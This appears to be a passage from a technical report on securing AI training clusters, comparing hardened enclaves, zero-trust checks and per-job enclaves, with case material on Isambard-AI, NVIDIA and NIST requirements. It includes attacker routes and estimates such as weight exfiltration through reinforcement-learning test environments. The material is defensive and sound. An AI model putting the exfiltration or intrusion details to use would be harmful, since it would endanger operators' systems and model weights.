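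Haddock reports that experts considered the cost prohibitive only for identity, and only at the highest level. The study therefore gives little support for rejecting node certificates or basic access rules as too expensive. It supports the more limited claim that the last stages of zero trust may cost more than they are worth on this kind of machine.

These are also expectations rather than measurements, and Haddock does not say how many people took part. For data, the experts feared that protected memory regions would cause long delays. Later tests of full training on single servers found performance losses of 10% to 21%, which are substantial but not clearly prohibitive, though losses across many servers could be much larger. Managing identity is probably easier for an AI developer, which has far fewer users than a public supercomputer.

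At least one large facility has adopted a moderate version of zero trust. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024) describes the design of Isambard, a British national facility for AI and supercomputing. The design gives users only the access they need, limits the length of their sessions, and requires them to prove their identity again after a set time or when they ask for a new resource. The designers chose these rules to balance security with availability, usability and cost, rather than aim for the highest level of security everywhere.

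### The daily work of checking every node

Much of the work is keeping credentials valid. Reflection AI's job crashed because the credentials that identified it to other services had expired. The engineers made the software retry its requests, but the fix was not in the release they had prepared, so they had to add it during training.

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long a stolen key can be used, but create more chances for a failed renewal to stop the job. If 10,000 nodes renew their certificates every day, a 30-day run involves 300,000 renewals. If one in 100,000 failed, the job would stop about three times. Renewing a 24-hour certificate halfway through its life leaves 12 hours to retry, which should prevent nearly all of these stops. An operator could instead issue certificates that outlast the run, but would then need a reliable way to cancel a stolen one.

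Any administrative condition for joining can keep healthy machines out. After a hardware replacement on Lablup's cluster, the repaired nodes could not rejoin because nobody had renewed their GPU licences. The scheduler could not assemble the 60 nodes it needed, and its automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators later switched to licences that could move between machines. A missing certificate or an outdated list of approved firmware would have the same effect.

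Encryption needs a key service, and a job that restarts 80 times a day may depend on that service at every restart. The operator therefore has to run several copies of it and protect them as carefully as the model weights. According to Lee's summary of the 2025 meeting on government supercomputers, specialists still wanted standard designs for connecting such a service.

The storage and computing power that logging needs depend mainly on what the operator records. If every node in a 10,000-node cluster writes 1,000 events per second at 500 bytes each, the cluster produces 432 terabytes of logs a day. At ten events per second, it produces 4.3 terabytes. Lee reports that how much Linux's audit system slows a machine depends on the workload and even on the order of the audit rules. A training node starts few programs and opens most of its connections at the beginning, so an operator could record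 logins, new programs and new connections without collecting much data.

Debugging is harder to reconcile with limited access, because engineers may need information from every node to find out why a job has stalled. Meta's diagnostic tool collects records from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds, and in a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A central tool like this is more secure than letting engineers log in to thousands of machines, provided it can only read performance records. Engineers still need fuller access to diagnose some faults, and protected memory hides a program's state from them as well as from intruders.

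All this needs staff. Reflection AI had two people on call throughout its run, in 24-hour shifts. Staffing one post day and night takes about five employees, so two security posts would need ten, at a total of $3 million a year if each employee costs $300,000. Running 80,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 each per hour costs $3.8 million a day. Losing 0.2% of that to false alarms would cost about $2.9 million a year, and losing 21% would cost about $290 million. Staff are therefore cheap relative to the accelerators, and the operator can afford to spend heavily on reducing false alarms.

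### The daily work of an enclave

A hardened enclave avoids most of these problems, but everything that enters it has to wait for review, which can slow training. For most of Reflection AI's run, 73.2% of the time went into useful training. After a planned restart that brought in several fixes, the figure rose to 92.3%. If a review had delayed those fixes by a week, the company would have lost the equivalent of 1.3 days of training.

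That company's ordinary practice was already close to an enclave's rules in one respect. It froze the code before the run, built a single software image in advance and tested it on a smaller scale. Signing that image too would add little work for an operator. Pretraining therefore seems to suit an enclave well, as long as there is a fast procedure for urgent repairs.

Reinforcement learning is harder to keep inside an enclave. Reflection AI trained its model on software tasks in huge numbers of disposable test environments, spread over several cloud regions and providers because one cluster could not create them fast enough. Those environments also needed software packages from outside. The company directed many requests to internal copies and logged permitted traffic, but some requests still went to external services. An enclave confined to one building would have to host the environments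 and the services they use, or send the model's actions across its boundary.

Restricted access also keeps out people who could help. The OLMo 2 report calls close collaboration with hardware vendors indispensable during the first tests of its clusters. On the Korean cluster, five organisations shared one monitoring system and together found a storage bottleneck that appeared only with about 60 nodes. Lablup believes no single team could have isolated it. Inside an enclave, the vendors' engineers would need clearance and an escort, or would have to work from summaries the operator chose to release.

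The effect on research may be the largest drawback, and it is the hardest to measure. Researchers can test ideas outside the enclave, so only work that needs the protected weights has to wait. But if better algorithms triple effective computing power each year, as RAND estimates, delaying a developer's research by a month would be equivalent to losing about 9% of the developer's computing power. That is close to the smallest loss of training performance measured for confidential computing. Haddock says the isolated systems that US agencies have built for sensitive work are very expensive and make it difficult to share information.

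The SL5 draft also requires at least two people in a protected area at all times, which again means about ten employees per area. Lee's summary mentions equipment contracts that require the removal of Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS hardware and set citizenship or clearance conditions for the supplier's staff. These terms reduce the choice of suppliers and probably raise the price.

### After a confirmed intrusion

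The two designs differ most after an operator finds an intruder on one node. In an enclave without internal checks, the intruder could have reached any other machine, and there may be no record of whether it did. The operator therefore has to replace every password and key, reinstall every operating system, and check the firmware on every node, including the management controllers.

How long this takes depends on whether the operator can trust remote installation. If so, most of the work can run in parallel. Reflection AI tests each repaired node for 2 to 2.5 hours before returning it to service, and thousands of nodes could be tested this way at once. A well-prepared operator might therefore finish in three days. But some malware on management controllers reports updates as installed without installing them. If a technician has to spend an hour on each of 10,000 nodes, 50 technicians working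 eight hours a day need 25 days. Leaving the accelerators idle for that long would cost about $96 million at the assumed price of computing.

With checks at each node, the operator may be able to show that an intruder could contact only a limited group of machines, say 100. The operator can then cancel those machines' certificates, replace any keys they shared with others and bring in spares, and the job might resume within a day. The evidence is trustworthy only if the logs are on a separate system, the checks were working and the intruder did not use a flaw that all the nodes share. If the intruder reached the scheduler, the key service or the server that distributes system images, the operator has to rebuild everything under either design.

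Neither design saves the training done since the break-in, because false gradients from one node would have affected the weights on all of them. If the intruder was present for ten days, the cautious choice is to return to a checkpoint from before the break-in and repeat ten days of training. Meta has a tool that repeats training steps on different servers and compares the results, which could help find a node that still computes wrongly but would miss one whose intruder had stopped interfering.

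An operator can go back ten days only if a checkpoint that old still exists. Reflection AI's full checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, so keeping one a day for a month would take 231 terabytes, a small amount for a large cluster. But old checkpoints make theft easier, so an operator could keep them encrypted and offline, and store the keys somewhere else.

By a rough estimate, if per-node checks shorten the interruption from 25 days to one, and the chance of a confirmed intrusion is 5% a year, they save an average of 1.2 days of computing a year. False alarms, at one per 100,000 node-days and half an hour each, would take up about 0.8 days of that. The remainder would not make up for the staff or any slowdown from encryption. If remote installation is trustworthy and the whole cluster can be back in three days, the checks save only 0.1 days a year, and the operator needs a different reason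 to check every node.

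## Designs that combine a boundary with checks inside

Checks on administrators, the management plane and storage slow training only slightly, and they protect the systems from which an intruder could reach every node. Checks on training traffic slow it far more. A common compromise is therefore to keep the cluster's outer boundary, check every request to the sensitive systems, and treat the nodes of each training job as a per-job enclave, in which they trust each other while the job runs.

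### The life of a per-job enclave

The full version of this design would work as follows:

1. An engineer logs in through the access zone and submits a job. The scheduler checks whether that person may run that program on that many nodes.
2. The scheduler chooses the nodes. Each attests its firmware and software, and a spare replaces any node that fails.
3. A management service gives the job a network label and, if the operator encrypts the fabric, a key. The network cards and switches then drop traffic from outside the job.
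4. The storage service gives each node a temporary credential to read its own part of the starting checkpoint and write its part of new ones.
5. During training, the nodes exchange gradients freely, but every request to storage or the management plane still needs permission.
6. When the job ends, the label and credentials expire. The operator clears the accelerators' memory and checks the firmware before the next job.

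A per-job enclave requires few authorisation decisions during a run. If 10,000 nodes save a checkpoint every 33 minutes, as Meta's system does, the storage service handles about five requests per second. If each node instead needed one permission every 1.5 milliseconds for an all-reduce among its accelerators, the cluster would need 6.7 million decisions per second. *Zero Trust in HPC Centers*, a conference session outline by Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee, lists per-request authorisation for parallel jobs as an open problem. The per-job enclave avoids this problem by authorising the whole job once.

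Like per-node verification, the design assumes that an attacker will eventually control a machine inside the boundary. It still grants some access based on a machine's place on the network, because a node that belongs to a job can reach the job's other nodes. Like the enclave approach, it treats a job as one subject and assumes that the overhead of checks between its nodes outweighs their benefit, but it does not rely on the outer boundary alone.

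### Known attacks against this design

The design would probably have helped most against the attacks that used stolen passwords and open schedulers. In the 2020 supercomputer intrusions, a stronger login check might have kept the attacker out. If that check had failed, the attacker could have used only the nodes assigned to the stolen account, which would still have been enough to mine cryptocurrency.

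In the Ray attacks, the scheduler accepted jobs from strangers, so a check on submissions would have stopped the attacks at the start. But if an attacker hijacks a program already using Ray inside a legitimate job, Ray can run the attacker's code on every node in that job. The network label only keeps the code from spreading to other jobs.

The malicious PyTorch package would have passed every check if the operator had approved it, because each node would have correctly attested that it was running the approved software. False gradients would also pass these checks.

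The design closes the route through the management controllers only if the operator also keeps the controllers from contacting each other and either disables the link between each node and its own controller or requires a credential on that link.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 accelerators. It follows the four-zone architecture of Guo and colleagues and combines strict checks on access and management with a lightly checked fabric. According to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, thousands of people have used the national programme it belongs to, for hundreds of projects. Its designers therefore could not assume that the owners of different jobs trust each other.

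*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* describes how users and administrators enter Isambard-AI separately. Users prove their identity to their own institution, and Isambard-AI then checks which projects they belong to. The centre does not store their passwords, but issues a signed SSH certificate, which they present at a jump host, a guarded machine that leads to the login nodes. Administrators have a second account with a different identity provider and reach the management zone over their own private network. Someone who stole a student's account would have no administrator rights and no direct path to the management zone.

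McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, describe further checks inside the management plane. Every request to a management service needs a valid token, and the narrowest permission allows one type of operation at one address. The services also authenticate each other with certificates. An intruder who took over the monitoring service, for example, could not use it to reinstall nodes unless that service already had permission. Users' programs never run on the main storage servers, which administrators can reach only through two dedicated ports.

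Isambard-AI uses a simpler check in its network fabric. Its HPE Slingshot network puts a label in every RDMA packet to show which virtual network the packet belongs to. The hardware keeps traffic with different labels apart, and users cannot see or change the labels. Nodes with the same label can communicate without permission from a policy service. The labels do not encrypt traffic, so they do not protect it from someone who taps a cable.

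Jobs that share a node are harder to separate. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this on a group of Isambard-AI's nodes using Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are isolated packages that share one operating system. Normally, all the containers on a node share its RDMA devices. Kubernetes's own network rules apply to ordinary traffic and have little effect on RDMA.

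The team adopted a method from *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) that ties the right to use a label to the container's network namespace, an identifier that programs inside the container cannot change. In tests, containers with the same label could communicate, and changing one container's label cut the connection. To simulate theft, the researchers then gave a third container a valid label and service number that belonged to another. It still could not connect, because it was in the wrong namespace.

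This was only a preliminary test, and the attack came from a container. An intruder with root on the node itself would control the driver that checks the namespace, and could presumably claim another job's label. Ultra Ethernet's job numbers have the same weakness.

The labels had no meaningful effect on speed. A small message took about 3.11 microseconds with or without them. Kubernetes itself did add a delay, as the same message took only 2.22 microseconds without it. An all-reduce in a ring of 1,000 nodes has 1,998 stages, so an extra 0.89 microseconds per stage would add 1.8 milliseconds. A 20-second training step with 1,000 all-reduces, none overlapping with computation, would take 9% longer. Containers launched directly by Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers, did not have this delay. The team expects Slurm to keep running the largest jobs.

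Watson and colleagues also found several problems that they would need to fix before offering this as a regular service:

- Programs that use the fabric run in a privileged part of Kubernetes, which exposes more of the node to attack and undermines the isolation.
- Each network card has resources for only three isolated groups of containers.
- Finished jobs kept their labels until somebody deleted them, so the supply gradually ran out. The team now makes the jobs expire automatically.
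- The software that connects containers to the network devices came from agricultural sensor systems and is probably no longer maintained.

### What NVIDIA requires of cloud operators

NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* is part of the company's requirements for AI clouds. It covers most parts of the combined design:

| Area | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nodes and programs | Authenticated identities with short-lived credentials |
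| Administrators | Multi-factor authentication on every administrative interface |
| Tenants | Physical or logical isolation of networks, data, computing and storage, with separate control systems |
| Management controllers | A dedicated network that administrators can enter only through a jump host |
| Start-up | A hardware security chip and Secure Boot |
| Change of tenant | Erasure of drives and accelerator memory, and a reset of the security chip and BIOS |
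| Network traffic | Encryption and mutual authentication inside the cluster and across its boundary |

The last requirement applies to "all east-west and north-south network traffic". East-west traffic passes between machines inside a data centre, so the requirement, read literally, covers gradients. It does not mention RDMA, but it requires mutual TLS "or equivalent". TLS cannot run on RDMA traffic, so an operator would need encryption in the network card.

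Some of the other requirements leave gaps. Putting the controllers on a separate network leaves the link inside each machine open. The list requires Secure Boot but does not require a node to attest its state to another machine. Operators must keep security logs for at least 30 days, which is shorter than Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run. An operator who kept only the minimum could find an intruder at the end of such a run and have no record of the break-in.

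One useful rule requires the operator to specify which technology filters traffic at the network's edge and exactly where it sits in the data path. A customer can then see whether the filter is on a separate network card or elsewhere.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a specification from ETSI, the European standards body, calls for isolation between users of the same accelerator and separate keys for each tenant. The specification also prohibits remote access to root accounts.

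These documents set requirements but do not show how a frontier developer has divided up its own training cluster. AWS's templates for customers building clusters that follow NIST's supercomputer guidance do not show this either. Anthropic's reports are more relevant because they describe clusters that block outbound traffic by default and internal services that verify each other's identity. But a company could do both and still let all its accelerators trust each other.

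### NIST's draft for AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson keep the four zones of the supercomputer guidance but expand their functions. In the access zone, a gateway handles requests to AI models and may screen those requests for attacks. The management zone has to monitor more users, more data transfers and the models, usually through a security operations centre. The storage zone relies more on object storage, which holds data as separate items instead of in folders, and exchanges more data with outside systems.

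The AI draft differs more from the supercomputer overlay in its advice on trust. The overlay treats the four zones as one unified component, and its draft advised against additional authorisation for stored data once a user is inside. The AI draft recommends strict, continuous authentication and authorisation for every user, device, application and workflow.

Under the heading "Zero-Trust vs. Nurturing Trust", it combines this with hardware security, including confidential computing and chips that verify software before it runs. The two ideas work well together, although the heading contrasts them. Under zero trust, a node's location is no longer a reason to trust it, and attestation gives the operator evidence for admitting it. The same reasoning applies to a per-job enclave that admits only nodes that have attested their state.

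The draft does not define "continuous" for a training job. It could mean a fresh attestation every hour or a decision for every collective operation, and these would affect speed very differently. Guo and Tomlinson say that organisations can balance security with performance, but they do not say where on the fabric the checks should go. An operator could therefore cite the draft to support either a per-job enclave or much stricter checks.

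Several of its other recommendations are easier to apply:

- **Human approval.** A person should give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. An operator could extend this to exporting a checkpoint or changing the system image, which happen rarely enough for a person to review.
- **Limits at the gateways.** Some high-security data centres may limit the rate of data entering and leaving. NIST thus accepts a tool that enclave designs rely on, though it gives no figures.
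- **Monitoring.** The operator should watch how programs communicate with each other inside the cluster. FAI warns that ordinary monitoring techniques may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems. Recording how much each node sends, and to whom, would take much less capacity than inspecting the contents.
- **Faster recovery.** If a node fails during a step, the others can recompute only the lost part instead of returning to a checkpoint. This would also make it cheaper to remove a node on suspicion.

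The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to related work. It describes itself as a foundation for later guidelines. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

NIST held a workshop on the subject a few days before it published the draft. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) says the workshop aimed to hear what the field needed and discuss current and future standards. Lowell Wofford's talk, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", was meant to compare security patterns in supercomputing and AI. Wofford co-wrote NIST's four-zone guidance, so his answer would be useful here, but no slides or recording of the talk appear to be public.

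The text of RAND's SL3 standard does not appear to be public either. The NIST (2026) agenda lists a talk on it by Jair Aguirre and one on the stricter SL5 standard by Lisa Thiergart. It also lists a talk by two HPE researchers on protecting AI work with trusted execution environments and attestation among several parties.

### Clusters with one owner or many

Isolating jobs from each other protects a shared cluster much better than one that runs a single large job. Suppose an attacker compromises a random node in a cluster of 10,000 and can then reach every other node in the same job. If the jobs have *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and so on nodes, the average number within reach is

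(*n*₁² + *n*₂² + *n*₃² + …) / 10,000

The sizes are squared because a larger job is more likely to contain the compromised node and also exposes more nodes if it does.

| Jobs on the cluster | Average number of nodes within reach |
|---|---|
| 100 jobs of 100 nodes | 100 |
| One job of 8,000 nodes and 20 of 100 | 6,420 |
| One job of 10,000 nodes | 10,000 |

When one job uses the whole cluster, the per-job enclave gives no more protection on the fabric than a boundary around the computing zone. The combined design still protects the management plane and storage, but the network labels add almost nothing.

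Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in shared clusters, where users want to keep their data private, the owner of a model wants to protect its weights, and the operator of the data centre has to guard against harmful code from its tenants. A developer that rents a cluster cannot rely entirely on a boundary that somebody else controls, so it has more reason to pay for confidential computing, which hides the weights from the operator as well as from intruders. A developer that owns its cluster still has to consider dishonest staff, but it can choose the staff and inspect the boundary itself.

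A single owner can also be slower to grant access. At Bristol, once a project has approval, the portal can create accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, which suits a programme with thousands of users. A company with a few dozen people working on a secret model can have somebody review each request.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

A company may need different designs for different stages of its work, because the quality of the boundary and how much removing a node disrupts the work both vary by stage.

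| Workload | What crosses the boundary | Effect of removing one node | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Mostly data and approved software going in, with little coming out | The whole job, or a large replica, has to recover | Hard outer boundary, checks when nodes join, trust within the job |
| Reinforcement learning with agents | Commands to test environments, and results back | Small for a test environment, large for a training node | One enclave for nodes with weights, with every test environment outside it |
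| Inference | Requests and answers, often from the public | One copy of the model stops | A separate enclave for each copy, with strict checks on each |

Pre-training is the workload best suited to an enclave, because the software can stay almost unchanged for weeks and the job needs to send very little data outside the cluster. False alarms are expensive, so the operator has good reason to check nodes thoroughly before they join and then leave the training traffic alone, unless the network cards can encrypt it at full speed.

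Reinforcement learning with agents brings less trustworthy programs into the system. Some nodes update the weights, others run copies of the model to generate actions, and test environments carry out those actions. The first two groups need the weights and have to exchange them often. If the model is 2 terabytes and each copy receives new weights every ten minutes, each copy needs 3.3 gigabytes per second on average. It therefore makes sense to put both groups in one enclave.

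The test environments belong outside the boundary because they run code that a model has written. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a malicious program may escape from a container and reach the host machine. The environments mostly exchange text with the model, so they do not need the RDMA fabric. An operator can leave out the RDMA device and control their traffic with ordinary network filters, which avoids most of the difficulties in the Isambard-AI trial. The environments should also run on separate machines from the weights, in case a program does escape.

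Limiting the data sent to these environments helps less than it would in pre-training. If 10,000 environments each receive 10 kilobytes of commands per minute, together they receive 144 gigabytes a day. An attacker who could use all that capacity could send them a 500-gigabyte compressed copy of the model in about three and a half days. The operator therefore also has to stop the environments from sending data onwards, which is difficult if they are spread over several cloud providers, as Reflection AI's were. However, the operator can shut down a suspicious environment and lose only one attempt at a task.

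In inference, each copy of the model can work alone. If a service runs 500 copies, taking one offline for an inspection removes 0.2% of its capacity, whereas doing the same in pre-training could stop thousands of nodes. Strict automatic checks are therefore much more practical in inference. Confidential computing may be too, since it slowed carefully tuned inference by only 1.5% to 3% in one set of tests.

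Separate copies of a model have little reason to contact each other, so the operator can give each its own network label. Watson and colleagues ran a model with 405 billion weights across two nodes this way, and the isolation did not noticeably harm performance. But every copy contains the whole model, so a thief who breaks into one does not need to reach the others. The isolation therefore limits tampering and the theft of users' data more than it protects the weights.

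Inference also has the most exposed boundary if the public can use the model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities with strict partitions, one-way links and formal methods (mathematical proofs that parts of the system behave as specified). RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. A public chat service would be harder to run in such a facility because it has to send out much more data.

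A company that moves nodes between these workloads must also keep an intruder from moving with them. A node that served the public last week could carry altered firmware into next week's training run. NVIDIA's rules for a change of tenant would be a sensible starting point even when both jobs belong to the same company, provided the operator also checks the firmware on the controller and network card. A network label cannot help here, because the scheduler has admitted the compromised node to the new job.
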